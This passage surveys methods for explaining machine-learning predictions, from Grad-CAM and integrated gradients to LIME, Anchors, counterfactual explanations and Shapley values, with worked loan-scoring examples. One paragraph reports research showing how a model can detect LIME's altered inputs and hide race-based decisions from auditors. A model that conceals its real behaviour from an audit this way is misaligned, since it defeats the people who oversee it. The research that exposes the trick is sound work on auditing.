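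Zhou and colleagues compared their maps with gradients by using each to draw boxes around objects. With the GoogLeNet network, the error over five guesses was 43.0 per cent for class activation maps and 50.6 per cent for gradients. But they had to alter each network and train it further, which usually made classification 1 to 2 percentage points less accurate. This is also a drawback for someone who wants to understand the original network, because the map explains the altered one.

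Grad-CAM, from October 2016, needs no changes to the network. It replaces the weights with average gradients:

αₖ = average over all positions of the gradient of the class score for unit k's activation

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖ × activations of unit k)

In a network of the kind Zhou and colleagues built, αₖ equals wₖ apart from a constant factor, so Grad-CAM gives the same map with the negative values removed. In the example above, only the 4 in the top left remains. In other networks, later layers may combine the activations in complicated ways, and a single average gradient per unit is only an approximation.

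Selvaraju and colleagues compared the methods on the network VGG-16. With one guess, Grad-CAM's localisation error was 56.5 per cent, compared with 57.2 per cent for class activation maps on a modified network and 61.1 per cent for gradients. With five guesses, class activation maps did slightly better, with an error of 45.1 per cent compared with 46.4 per cent for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's advantage was therefore that it did not require changing the network, because the modified network misclassified 33.4 per cent of the pictures on the first guess, compared with 30.4 per cent for the original.

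Grad-CAM's maps are coarse. VGG-16's last convolutional layer has a 14-by-14 grid, so the map can show where a cat is but not whether its stripes matter. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore enlarged the map, multiplied it by the guided backpropagation image, and called the result Guided Grad-CAM. In their experiments, people without training could use these pictures to tell a stronger network from a weaker one even when both gave the same answers.

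Localisation is an imperfect test of an explanation. If a network recognises a butterfly partly by the leaf it sits on, an accurate heatmap should highlight the leaf, but a test that uses bounding boxes around the butterfly would count that as an error.

### Saturation and baselines

The flat stretches that Baehrens and colleagues had described in 2009 are common in neural networks. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a very small example, a network with one feature:

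f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, as if x had no effect, even though changing x from 0 to 2 accounts for the whole output of 1. Two methods from 2016 and 2017 solve this problem by comparing the input with a baseline, here x = 0.

Avanti Shrikumar and colleagues introduced the first of them, DeepLIFT, in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016). DeepLIFT runs the network on both the input and the baseline and records how much every unit's activation differs between the two runs. It then divides the difference in the output among the features so that their contributions add up to the whole difference. For a unit that transforms its total input, *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) gives the basic "Rescale" rule, which uses a ratio in place of the gradient:

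multiplier = (change in the unit's output) / (change in the unit's total input)

In the example, the total input to the hidden unit is 1 − x, which changes from 1 to −1, a difference of −2. The unit's output changes from 1 to 0, a difference of −1. The multiplier is −1 / −2 = 0.5. Multiplying along the path from x to the output gives (−1) × 0.5 × (−1) = 0.5. Since x changed by 2, its contribution is 0.5 × 2 = 1.

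The fuller version, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), added the RevealCancel rule, which treats positive and negative contributions separately. For example, a network can compute the smaller of two numbers a and b as a − max(0, a − b). With a = 3, b = 1 and a baseline of zero for both, the output is 1. The gradient and the Rescale rule attribute the whole output to b, while RevealCancel attributes 0.5 to each number.

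Sundararajan and colleagues objected that DeepLIFT and LRP can explain the same function in different ways. These two networks give the same output for every a and b:

network 1: max(0, max(0, a) − 1 − max(0, b))

network 2: max(0, max(0, a − 1) − max(0, b))

Both networks output 1 when a = 3 and b = 1, and 0 at a baseline of zero. The Rescale rule gives a contribution of 1.5 for a and −0.5 for b in network 1, but 2 and −1 in network 2. Ratios of large changes do not combine from layer to layer as gradients do, so the result depends on how the network arranges its calculation. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) calls this a failure of "implementation invariance".

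Whether it is a fault depends on what the explanation is for. An explanation of how the output depends on the features should be the same for both networks, but someone who wants to know how a particular network computes its output may prefer one that distinguishes them.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues, who worked at Google, proposed a method that uses only true gradients but collects them along the way from the baseline to the input:

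attribution of feature i = (xᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average gradient for feature i along the straight line from the baseline to x

In the saturation example, the gradient is 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then 0 as x goes from 1 to 2. The average gradient is 0.5 and x changes by 2, so the integrated gradient is 0.5 × 2 = 1. For both networks in the previous example, the method gives 1.5 for a and −0.5 for b. In practice, a program computes the gradient at 20 to 300 points along the line and averages the results.

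The attributions always add up to the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline, a property Sundararajan and colleagues named completeness. They chose the method by such properties because they had found no experiment that could distinguish a bad explanation of a good model from a good explanation of a bad model. For example, if an experimenter scrambles the most important pixels and the score falls, the cause may be that the network has never seen a picture like that.

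Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only methods that collect gradients along a path have all the properties they wanted, and that only the straight path treats interchangeable features equally. Economists had used the same formula since the 1970s to share out costs. In 2022, Daniel Lundstrom and colleagues found that the uniqueness argument did not carry over directly from economics to neural networks and needed an additional condition. Even with that condition, choosing a method involves some judgement. When a function returns the smaller of two inputs, 1 and 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the 1, while a rival method from economics splits it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues called the choice "somewhat subjective".

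The baseline can change the explanation completely. Suppose the bank explains Ben's score of −1 with Ana as the baseline. They differ only in income, which is 5 for Ana and 3 for Ben. The gradient for income is 3 on the first half of the line from Ana to Ben and 0 on the second, so the attribution is −2 × 1.5 = −3, which is the whole difference between their scores. But if the baseline is an applicant with no income and no debt, whose score is 0, the gradient for income is 0 along the whole line, so income gets an attribution of 0 and debt gets −1.

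Both explanations are complete, but someone who read only the second could conclude that a higher income would not help Ben, when the bank would give him a loan if he earned $50,000. Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). For models as flexible as neural networks, methods like integrated gradients can do no better than guessing at questions such as how the output would respond to a change in a feature. Bilodeau and colleagues recommended choosing the question first and then running the model on inputs altered to test it.

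### SmoothGrad

Gradient heatmaps of photographs usually look like scattered specks. Daniel Smilkov and colleagues suggested in *SmoothGrad* (2017) that the specks come from gradients that fluctuate sharply between almost identical pictures. They added random noise to the picture many times and averaged the resulting maps:

SmoothGrad map = (1/n) × Σ gradient at (picture + noise)

About 50 noisy copies were enough to produce a much cleaner map. SmoothGrad does not fix saturation. At x = 2 in the earlier example, a little noise leaves every copy on the flat stretch, so the average gradient is still 0. Smilkov and colleagues judged the maps mainly by how they looked, as most researchers in this area had done since 2013.

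### The sanity checks

In October 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that the appearance of a saliency map can be misleading. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* introduced two tests, starting from the idea that an explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned.

In the first test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones. They began with the layer nearest the output and worked back towards the input, comparing the heatmap at each stage with the original. They also randomised single layers while leaving the others intact. The networks included a large one trained on ImageNet (Inception v3) and smaller ones trained on digits and pictures of clothing.

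In the second test, they shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. Such a network has learned nothing general about digits, so its heatmaps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct labels. In both tests, they compared the heatmaps by eye and with several numerical measures of similarity.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed, but guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed because their images hardly changed when the higher layers were randomised. So a person looking at a sharp outline of a bird could not tell whether the network had learned to recognise birds. Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network, produces similar images.

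The results for integrated gradients were mixed. Its heatmaps still resembled the picture after randomisation, partly because the method multiplies the averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets an attribution of 0, whatever the network has learned.

Mukund Sundararajan and Ankur Taly had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in June 2018. They argued that the similarity arose because the analysis ignored the signs of the attributions and included pixels whose attributions must be 0 because of the baseline. When they corrected for both, the attributions from the random and trained networks were uncorrelated. This is a good defence of the attribution values, but many heatmaps leave out the signs, so a viewer may still see the resemblance.

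In 2018, Weili Nie, Yang Zhang and Ankit Patel explained why guided backpropagation fails. They showed mathematically that it and the deconvnet partly reconstruct the input picture, which makes their heatmaps sharp but has little to do with the model's decision. In *When Explanations Lie* (2019), Leon Sixt and colleagues tested a wider range of methods that modify the backward rules, including versions of LRP. They found that all except DeepLIFT were insensitive to the network's later layers.

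Later replies questioned the tests. In 2021, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued that the results depend on the task. If the object is alone in the picture, like a digit on a black background, a trained and a random network may both respond mainly to the object, so their heatmaps can be similar even if the method isn't faulty. Some of the original conclusions did not hold in experiments on specially designed tasks.

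Alexander Binder, one of the inventors of LRP, and colleagues raised two further objections in 2022. They argued that randomising the top layers preserves the strongest activations below them, which are likely to still affect the output strongly, so the heatmap should stay partly the same. They also showed that uninformative noisy maps can score well on the test.

These objections make the tests unsuitable for ranking methods. The case against guided backpropagation still holds, because the mathematical explanation of its failure does not depend on the tests. A method that passes the tests may still be wrong, since passing shows only that its heatmaps depend on the network in some way.

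### Gradient attribution for language models

Researchers had applied these methods to text by 2017, when *What is relevant in a text document?* used LRP to highlight the words that led a classifier to sort a document into a category. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a long list of numbers called an embedding. A program can multiply each number by its gradient and add up the products to get one score per token. If the model writes text, the program must repeat this for every token of the answer that the user wants to explain.

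Integrated gradients need a baseline, and text has no obvious equivalent of a black picture. Programmers often use an embedding of zeros or of a meaningless filler token. The points on the line between the baseline and the real embedding do not correspond to any words, so the network's behaviour there may be irrelevant to how it handles real text.

LRP needed new rules for attention, the mechanism by which a language model combines information from different tokens. Reduan Achtibat and colleagues published such rules as AttnLRP in 2024 and tested them on models including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral. In 2025, Yarden Bakish and colleagues argued that versions of LRP for these models still broke the 2015 conservation rule because they ignored the part of the model that represents token order, and proposed rules that include it.

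By 2025, much of the research on gradients in language models concerned internal parts instead of input tokens. Researchers use gradients to estimate what would happen if they replaced the activation of one part, without running the model again for each of many thousands of parts. They multiply the gradient by the change in the activation, much as Mozer and Smolensky did in 1988. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, attribution methods of this type were among the best at finding the parts responsible for a behaviour.

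Plain gradients can still fail badly in deep networks. In *RelP* (2025), Farnoush Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced activations and compared the measured effects with gradient-based estimates. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large (2019), the correlation was 0.006 with plain gradients and 0.956 with rules from LRP. This is stronger evidence for LRP than any heatmap of a photograph, because the experiment measured the correct values.

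A heatmap of the input tokens has a narrower use. If a model approves a loan application and the heatmap highlights the applicant's name, the bank has a reason to change the name and run the model again. But the heatmap does not show what the model did with the name. The bank also needs access to the model's weights to make a heatmap. Companies that sell access to a model without releasing its weights generally do not provide gradients, so their customers need methods that use only inputs and outputs.

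## When did methods for explaining one prediction of any model appear?

The first methods for explaining a single prediction of any model appeared in 2008. Earlier model-agnostic methods, such as TREPAN and permutation importance, explained only a model's overall behavior.

### Removing one feature at a time

Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, compared a model's prediction with the one it would make if it did not know a particular feature:

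contribution of a feature = prediction − prediction without that feature's value

Most models cannot run with a value missing, so Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko tried each of the feature's possible values and averaged the outputs, weighting each output by how common its value was. Suppose half the bank's applicants earn $50,000 and half earn $30,000. With Ben's debt, the small loan network gives these incomes scores of 2 and −1, which average 0.5. Ben's actual score is −1, so his income contributes −1.5, although its gradient was 0.

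Vincent Lemaire and colleagues published a similar method in the same year. Occlusion, from 2013, applies the same idea to photographs.

Removing one feature at a time fails when either of two features is enough. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a steady job or a guarantor, and Carla has both. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal. Removing either feature leaves the output at 1 because she still has the other. Both contributions are therefore 0, although the bank would refuse her if she had neither.

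The same research group turned to sets of features a year later in *Explaining instance classifications with interactions of subsets of feature values* (Strumbelj, Kononenko and Robnik-Sikonja, 2009). Removing both of Carla's features does change the output, but the number of possible sets doubles with each additional feature, and the method needs a rule for dividing a joint effect among the features. This work led the group to the Shapley value.

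### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. They released the paper in February 2016 and presented it at a conference that August. LIME fits a simple surrogate model, like TREPAN, but the surrogate only has to imitate the original near one case. It works as follows:

1. Divide the case into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels. The model itself may use quite different features.
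2. Make thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts removed. In a photograph, LIME turns the removed patches grey.
3. Run the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight that is larger the closer the copy is to the original.
5. Fit a weighted sum to the model's outputs, using no more than K parts. LIME first selects the parts with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then finds their weights by least squares.

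In symbols, if f is the original model and x is the case, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises:

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

L = Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

L measures how badly g imitates f on the altered copies z. D is the distance between a copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight π falls with distance. The complexity penalty Ω is infinite here if g uses more than K parts and zero otherwise.

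Carla's case has only four possible copies. Suppose each removed part halves a copy's weight. The best weighted sum is then 0.44 + 0.33 × job + 0.33 × guarantor, where each feature is 1 if present and 0 if removed:

| Copy | Weight | Model's output | LIME's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and guarantor | 1 | 1 | 1.11 |
| Job only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Guarantor only | 0.5 | 1 | 0.78 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0 | 0.44 |

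LIME gives equal credit to the job and the guarantor, which is better than giving both zero. But no weighted sum can reproduce an either-or rule exactly, and this one is most wrong for an applicant with neither. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that there may be no faithful explanation of this kind if the model is highly non-linear even near the case being explained. The choice of parts can also rule out a good explanation. If a model classifies sepia photographs as "retro", removing patches will not reveal that the colour of the whole picture is responsible.

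They tested whether LIME finds the right features by applying it to decision trees and logistic regressions that used at most ten features for any case, so the correct features were known. LIME found more than 90 per cent of them on average. A rival procedure that removed one word at a time did much worse on the trees, because removing a single word often left the output unchanged, as it does for Carla.

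They also examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism" with 94 per cent accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. This word appeared in 22 per cent of the training posts, 99 per cent of which were about atheism. On a new collection of religious and atheist web pages, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3 per cent. A second classifier, trained after people had removed many of the misleading words, did better on the web pages, with 69.0 per cent, but worse on the original test, with 88.6 per cent. Anyone who looked only at the original test would have chosen the worse classifier. Most of the people recruited online to compare the two classifiers' explanations chose the better classifier.

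### The husky and the wolf

In the best-known experiment in the 2016 paper, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies. They used 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, whatever the animal looked like.

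They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. The classifier got eight right but misclassified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they would trust the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, and answered the same questions.

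| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused much of this change, but the experiment had no comparison group that saw the photographs twice without explanations. Some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The classifier also had one crude fault that was well suited to LIME, which highlights patches of a picture, because snow occupies particular patches.

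### Why LIME's explanations vary

Because LIME chooses its altered copies at random, two runs on the same case can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues described the method as fairly robust to this sampling noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) traced LIME's uncertainty to several sources, including the random sampling and the choice of how close the copies should be to the original case.

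More copies reduce the noise from sampling, but they do not determine how large the neighbourhood should be. Suppose the bank explains Ben's score by varying his income and fitting a straight line to the network's outputs. With incomes of $20,000, $30,000 and $40,000, the score is always −1, so the line is flat and income appears not to matter. With incomes of $10,000, $30,000 and $50,000, the scores are −1, −1 and 2, and the best-fitting line rises by 0.75 for every $10,000. Both lines are correct fits, but an applicant who sees only one cannot tell what range of incomes it applies to.

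Several researchers tried to make LIME give the same explanation each time it is run. In 2019, Muhammad Rehman Zafar and Naimul Mefraz Khan replaced the random copies with real cases from the same cluster of the data. In 2021, Zhengze Zhou, Giles Hooker and Fei Wang used a statistical test to decide when LIME had enough copies to choose its features reliably. Both changes make LIME repeatable, but not necessarily accurate. In 2020, Damien Garreau and Ulrike von Luxburg proved that when the original model is linear, LIME's weights are proportional to the model's gradient, so LIME does find meaningful features. But they also showed that poorly chosen settings can make it miss important ones.

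A company could also exploit the altered copies to hide how its model works, because they often look unlike real data. Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues demonstrated this in 2019 with a model that could tell the two apart. It predicted reoffending from race alone for real defendants but used a harmless feature for the copies, and LIME's explanations showed the harmless feature. An auditor who relies on LIME therefore has to trust the model's supplier to some extent.

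### Anchors

In *Anchors* (2018), LIME's inventors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, made the related criticism that LIME does not show which other cases an explanation covers. For the sentence "This movie is not bad", LIME may report that "not" makes a positive classification more likely. A reader who applies this to "This movie is not good" will be wrong.

An anchor is an if-then rule that is enough to fix the prediction in nearly all cases. Rule A is an anchor for case x if x satisfies A and:

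P(f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A) ≥ 0.95

Here z is a randomly altered version of the case. The threshold is adjustable, and Ribeiro and colleagues used 0.95. The anchor for "This movie is not bad" is that the sentence contains both "not" and "bad". In the loan network, one anchor for Ben's refusal is an income of at most $40,000 and a debt of at least $20,000. Thrun's 1995 method could prove this rule from the network's weights, while Anchors tests it by running the model on samples.

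The search starts with an empty rule, which covers every case, and tries adding each possible condition. It runs the model on altered cases that satisfy each candidate rule, keeps the ten candidates that hold most reliably, and extends them in the same way. It draws more of these cases when it is hard to tell which of two candidates is more reliable. It returns the rule that covers the most cases among those that pass the threshold.

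Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with LIME in a study of 26 students. The students tried to predict a model's outputs for new cases, and could answer "I don't know" if they were not very confident. The models predicted whether someone had a high income, predicted whether a released prisoner would be arrested again, and answered questions about two pictures. These are the results without explanations and after one explanation of each kind:

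| Task | Correct when they answered: none / LIME / Anchors | Share of cases answered: none / LIME / Anchors |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 54.8% / 68.3% / 100.0% | 79.6% / 89.2% / 43.1% |
| Rearrest | 83.1% / 98.1% / 97.8% | 63.5% / 55.4% / 24.6% |
| First picture | 61.5% / 57.5% / 93.0% | 39.8% / 71.5% / 31.9% |
| Second picture | 68.4% / 76.3% / 98.9% | 30.8% / 54.2% / 27.3% |

On the first picture, LIME made the students answer more often but less accurately than without any explanation. Anchors made them much more accurate on three of the four tasks, but they answered fewer cases on all four. After a second explanation on the income task, however, students were more accurate with LIME (89.9 per cent) than with Anchors (87.4 per cent).

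Anchors are least useful for borderline decisions. For a man whose estimated probability of a high income was 0.57, the rule needed nine conditions, including his age range, occupation and race, so it covered hardly anyone else. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested that LIME may be better in such cases. Britain's Alan Turing Institute adds that the method must divide numbers such as income into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that checking the rules takes a lot of computation.

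### Counterfactual explanations

An applicant who has been refused a loan may care less about the reasons than about what would have led to approval. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the features that would have altered the output. Suppose a bank uses this formula, with amounts in units of $10,000, and approves anyone who scores 0 or more:

score = 0.5 × income − debts − 1

An applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 2 scores 2 − 2 − 1 = −1, so the bank refuses the loan. An income of 6 would raise the score to 0, and so would debts of 1. The bank could tell the applicant "you would have received the loan if you had earned $60,000" or "if you had owed $10,000". An income of $50,000 with debts of $15,000 would also be just enough. All of these explanations are true, so the bank has to choose which to give.

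The idea dates from at least 2000, when Michael Mannino and Murlikrishna Koushik published a method for what they called inverse classification. Given a case and a preferred category, the method searched for the cheapest changes that would move the case into that category. They intended it to help business managers explore their options, and tested several search procedures in simulations.

Martens and Provost (2011), in *Explaining Documents' Classifications*, used the idea to explain individual decisions about texts. Their working paper dates from March 2011, and a journal published the final version in 2014. They wanted to tell website owners and advertisers why a classifier had marked a page as unsuitable for advertisements. With tens of thousands of possible words, a list of every word's contribution would be unreadable. In the journal version, Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven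 Document Classifications*, define an explanation as a set of words with two properties:

- If someone removes all the words in the set from the document, the classification changes.
- If someone removes only some of them, it does not.

By this definition, the explanation for Carla's loan is her job and her guarantor together, so the method handles the case that removing one feature at a time could not. In a real example, a web page was no longer classified as adult content if six words were removed, including "welcome". That word seemed odd until Martens and Provost realised that adult sites often open with a message that welcomes visitors and makes them confirm their age. Explanations typically contained about a dozen words.

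The method only removes words, so it cannot show which added words would change a page's category. For Martens and Provost, explaining why a page had not been flagged was a different problem, because countless combinations of missing words could be the reason.

### The 2017 formula

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, gave the method its current name in machine learning and extended it to numbers such as income. They wrote during a debate about whether European data-protection law gives people a right to an explanation. They doubted that surrogates like LIME's would help people without technical training, partly because surrogates can give widely varying estimates of a feature's importance even when the model has only one feature. A counterfactual is much easier to understand because the reader doesn't need to know how the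 model works.

If x is the actual case and y′ is the desired output, their method looks for the altered case x′ that solves:

minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term penalises x′ for missing the desired output, and the second penalises it for being far from the actual case. The program starts with a modest λ, finds the best x′, and repeats this with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to y′. Unlike in training, the weights stay fixed and the input changes. Starting from different random points can produce several counterfactuals.

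The choice of distance d decides which counterfactual counts as closest. Wachter and colleagues recommended adding up the changes in all features, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, which is the median distance of its values from their median. In the loan example, suppose MADₖ is 2 for income and 0.5 for debts. Raising income from 4 to 6 then has a distance of 2 / 2 = 1, while reducing debts from 2 to 1 has a distance of 1 / 0.5 = 2, so the bank should report the higher income. If MADₖ were also 2 for debts, the distance for debts would be 1 / 2 = 0.5 and the bank should report the lower debts.

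Minimizing this distance tends to change few features, while minimizing a sum of squared changes spreads the change across more of them. Without scaling, the squared version would give an income of 4.4 and debts of 1.2, which is harder to remember and act on.

Wachter and colleagues showed how much the details matter, using a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. They searched for changes to each student's data that would produce an average predicted grade. With unscaled squared distances, the method assigned students meaningless values for race, such as 0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. When they allowed only 0 or 1 for race, the method raised one black student's grade-point average from 3.3 to an impossible 5.3. After they scaled the features, it raised that average only to 3.4 and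 the exam score from 28 to 33.4.

In all these versions, the counterfactuals for black students changed their race, which showed that the network treated them differently. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of many ways to change the output.

The same mathematics produces adversarial examples, inputs altered slightly to fool a model. In a photograph, the smallest change that switches a model's label from "dog" to "cat" may be a pattern of dots too faint to see. Wachter and colleagues concluded that counterfactuals would not be reliable for images until researchers could restrict the search to realistic pictures.

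### From explanation to advice

A counterfactual may fail as advice because the formula changes some features while holding the rest constant. Suppose the applicant with an income of 4 and debts of 2 borrows $5,000 for a training course and then earns $60,000. The loan raises the debts to 2.5, so the new score is 3 − 2.5 − 1 = −0.5 and the bank still refuses. Amir-Hossein Karimi and colleagues argued in 2020 that good advice therefore requires a model of how one feature affects another, which a bank rarely has. In 2018, Berk Ustun, Alexander Spangher and Yang Liu had dealt with the simpler problem of finding changes that a person can make, which excludes becoming younger. Their method worked for linear models and could show when no such change would be enough.

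### LIME and counterfactuals in 2025 and 2026

LIME and counterfactuals remain standard methods for models that use tables of named features. Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo (2024), in *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*, include both in their timeline of explainable AI, but note that the most popular methods often lack rigorous guarantees. They describe growing interest in formal methods, which use logic to find a minimal set of feature values sufficient for a prediction. Such a set resembles an anchor, but it must be proved sufficient instead of meeting the 95 per cent threshold.

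Counterfactuals also gained some legal support in February 2025, when the European Union's Court of Justice suggested that companies could explain an automated credit assessment by saying how the result would have changed if the personal data had been different.

*ContextCite* (2024), by Benjamin Cohen-Wang and colleagues, adapts LIME's procedure to language models. It removes random sentences from the documents given to a model, measures how likely the model still is to give the same answer, and fits a sparse weighted sum that predicts this likelihood from which sentences remain. The answer depended most on the sentences with the largest weights.

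Asking a language model to supply its own counterfactuals works less well. Harry Mayne and colleagues found in 2025 that models usually proposed changes far larger than necessary. When told to make the smallest possible change, they often proposed one that left their answer the same. A user can detect an unchanged answer by running the model once on the changed input, but has to search to find out whether a smaller change would have worked.

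## How did the Shapley value become an explanation method?

The Shapley value is a formula from game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1951. Statisticians were using the same calculation on regressions by 1980, and around 2010 two computer scientists in Ljubljana used it to explain single predictions of any classifier. Most users know it through SHAP, a method and software package from 2017.

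### Dividing the worth of a game

A cooperative game is a list of what every possible group of players could earn by working together. Shapley wanted to know what taking part in such a game is worth to each player. Game theory assumed that people can put a value on any prospect they face, including having to play another game. But the existing theory, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, had trouble valuing games in which players gain by cooperating. Shapley deduced a value for these games in *Notes on the N-Person Game — II* (1951), a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, and formally published it in *A value for n-person games* (1953).

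Suppose a baker can earn 1 (in thousands of dollars a week) alone, an assistant can earn 0 alone, and together they earn 2. If the baker starts work first, she adds 1 and the assistant then adds another 1. If the assistant starts first, he adds 0 and the baker then adds 2. Shapley's solution is to average over the possible orders:

baker = (1 + 2) / 2 = 1.5

assistant = (1 + 0) / 2 = 0.5

With more players, many orders put the same people ahead of a given player, so the formula groups them. If v(S) is the worth of a group S and there are n players, then:

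share of player i = Σ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The sum covers every group S that does not contain player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. Shapley (1967) described the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random" in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*.

Shapley derived the formula from three axioms. Later accounts usually list four:

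- Efficiency: the shares add up to what the whole group earns.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- Dummy: a player who adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- Additivity: if the players take part in two games, their shares in the combined game are the sums of their shares in the two.

The bakery example shows why only one answer satisfies these axioms. The bakery's earnings are the sum of two simpler games. In one, the group earns 1 whenever the baker is present, so the assistant is a dummy and the baker gets everything. In the other, the group earns 1 only if both are present, so by symmetry they get 0.5 each. Additivity then gives the baker 1.5 and the assistant 0.5. Any game can be built by adding and subtracting simple games like these.

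### Shares of a regression's accuracy

Statisticians arrived at the same calculation while trying to measure the importance of correlated features. R², a common measure of a regression's accuracy, is the share of the variation in the outcome that the regression accounts for. Suppose income alone accounts for 40 per cent of the variation in loan repayments, debt alone for 30 per cent, and both together for 50 per cent. Income adds 40 percentage points if it enters the regression first but only 20 if it enters second, so its measured importance depends on an arbitrary choice of order.

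In a 1980 textbook, Richard Lindeman, Peter Merenda and Ruth Gold proposed averaging each feature's contribution to R² over all the orders in which the features could enter the regression. This gives income 30 points and debt 20, for a total of 50. These averages are Shapley values, with the features as players and R² as the worth. In 1987 William Kruskal also argued for averaging over orders, and in 2001 Stan Lipovetsky and Michael Conklin made the link to game theory explicit. Since a regression learns its weights from data, the calculation was first applied to a trained model in 1980 or earlier.

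The method gives a global explanation and requires fitting a separate regression for every subset of the features. Ten features need 1,024 regressions, counting the one with no features, and thirty need more than a billion.

### From lesions to single predictions

In 2004, Alon Keinan and colleagues used the Shapley value to measure how much each part of a biological or artificial network contributes to its performance. They treated the parts as players, and the worth of a group was how well the network performed with all the other parts disabled. When two units can each do the other's job, removing one unit at a time, as Mozer and Smolensky had done, gives neither any credit, while the Shapley value splits the credit equally between them.

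The Ljubljana group had faced the same difficulty with features. In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) treated the features of one case as the players. The group's 2009 method had retrained the classifier on each set of features. The new method kept a single classifier and averaged its output over the possible values of the features treated as unknown.

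Their example has the same form as the loan to Carla, whom the bank approves because she has a steady job or a guarantor, and who has both. If both facts are unknown and every combination is equally likely, three of the four combinations lead to approval, so the average output is 3/4. Learning either fact raises it to 1, and learning the other then adds nothing. Each fact therefore adds 1/4 in one order and 0 in the other:

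job = guarantor = (1/4 + 0) / 2 = 1/8

The two shares add up to 1/4, the difference between Carla's output of 1 and the average. Removing one feature at a time had given both features zero.

An exact calculation still covers every set of features, so Štrumbelj and Kononenko estimated the values by sampling. To find the contribution of Ben's income, a program would do the following:

1. Put the features in a random order and pick random values for a comparison applicant.
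2. Build a mixed applicant with Ben's values for the features that come before income and the comparison applicant's values for those that come after it.
3. Run the model on this mixture twice, once with Ben's income and once with the comparison applicant's, and record the difference.
4. Repeat this many times and average the differences.

The number of runs depends on the precision required and no longer doubles with each added feature. A textbook chapter, *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*, credits Štrumbelj and Kononenko with the first use of Shapley values to explain single predictions. The journal received their manuscript in June 2009 and published it in January 2010. In a 2014 article, they drew the replacement values from the training data, which avoids treating rare and common values as equally likely.

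In 2016, Anupam Datta, Shayak Sen and Yair Zick independently proposed a nearly identical sampling method. They wanted to make automated decisions about people more transparent. Their framework, Quantitative Input Influence, could also measure how much a feature contributes to a difference between groups, such as men and women.

### SHAP

In November 2016, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington posted a short paper, *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*. The full version, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), came out six months later. In it, they named their method SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, and released software for it.

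They observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction by a sum of this kind:

explanation = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + …

Here zᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent, and φᵢ is its attribution. The six were LIME, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and three methods that already used Shapley values: regression shares, Štrumbelj and Kononenko's sampling, and Quantitative Input Influence. Lundberg and Lee then proved that only one explanation of this form has three properties:

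- Local accuracy: the attributions and φ₀ add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: an absent feature gets an attribution of 0.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its attribution does not fall.

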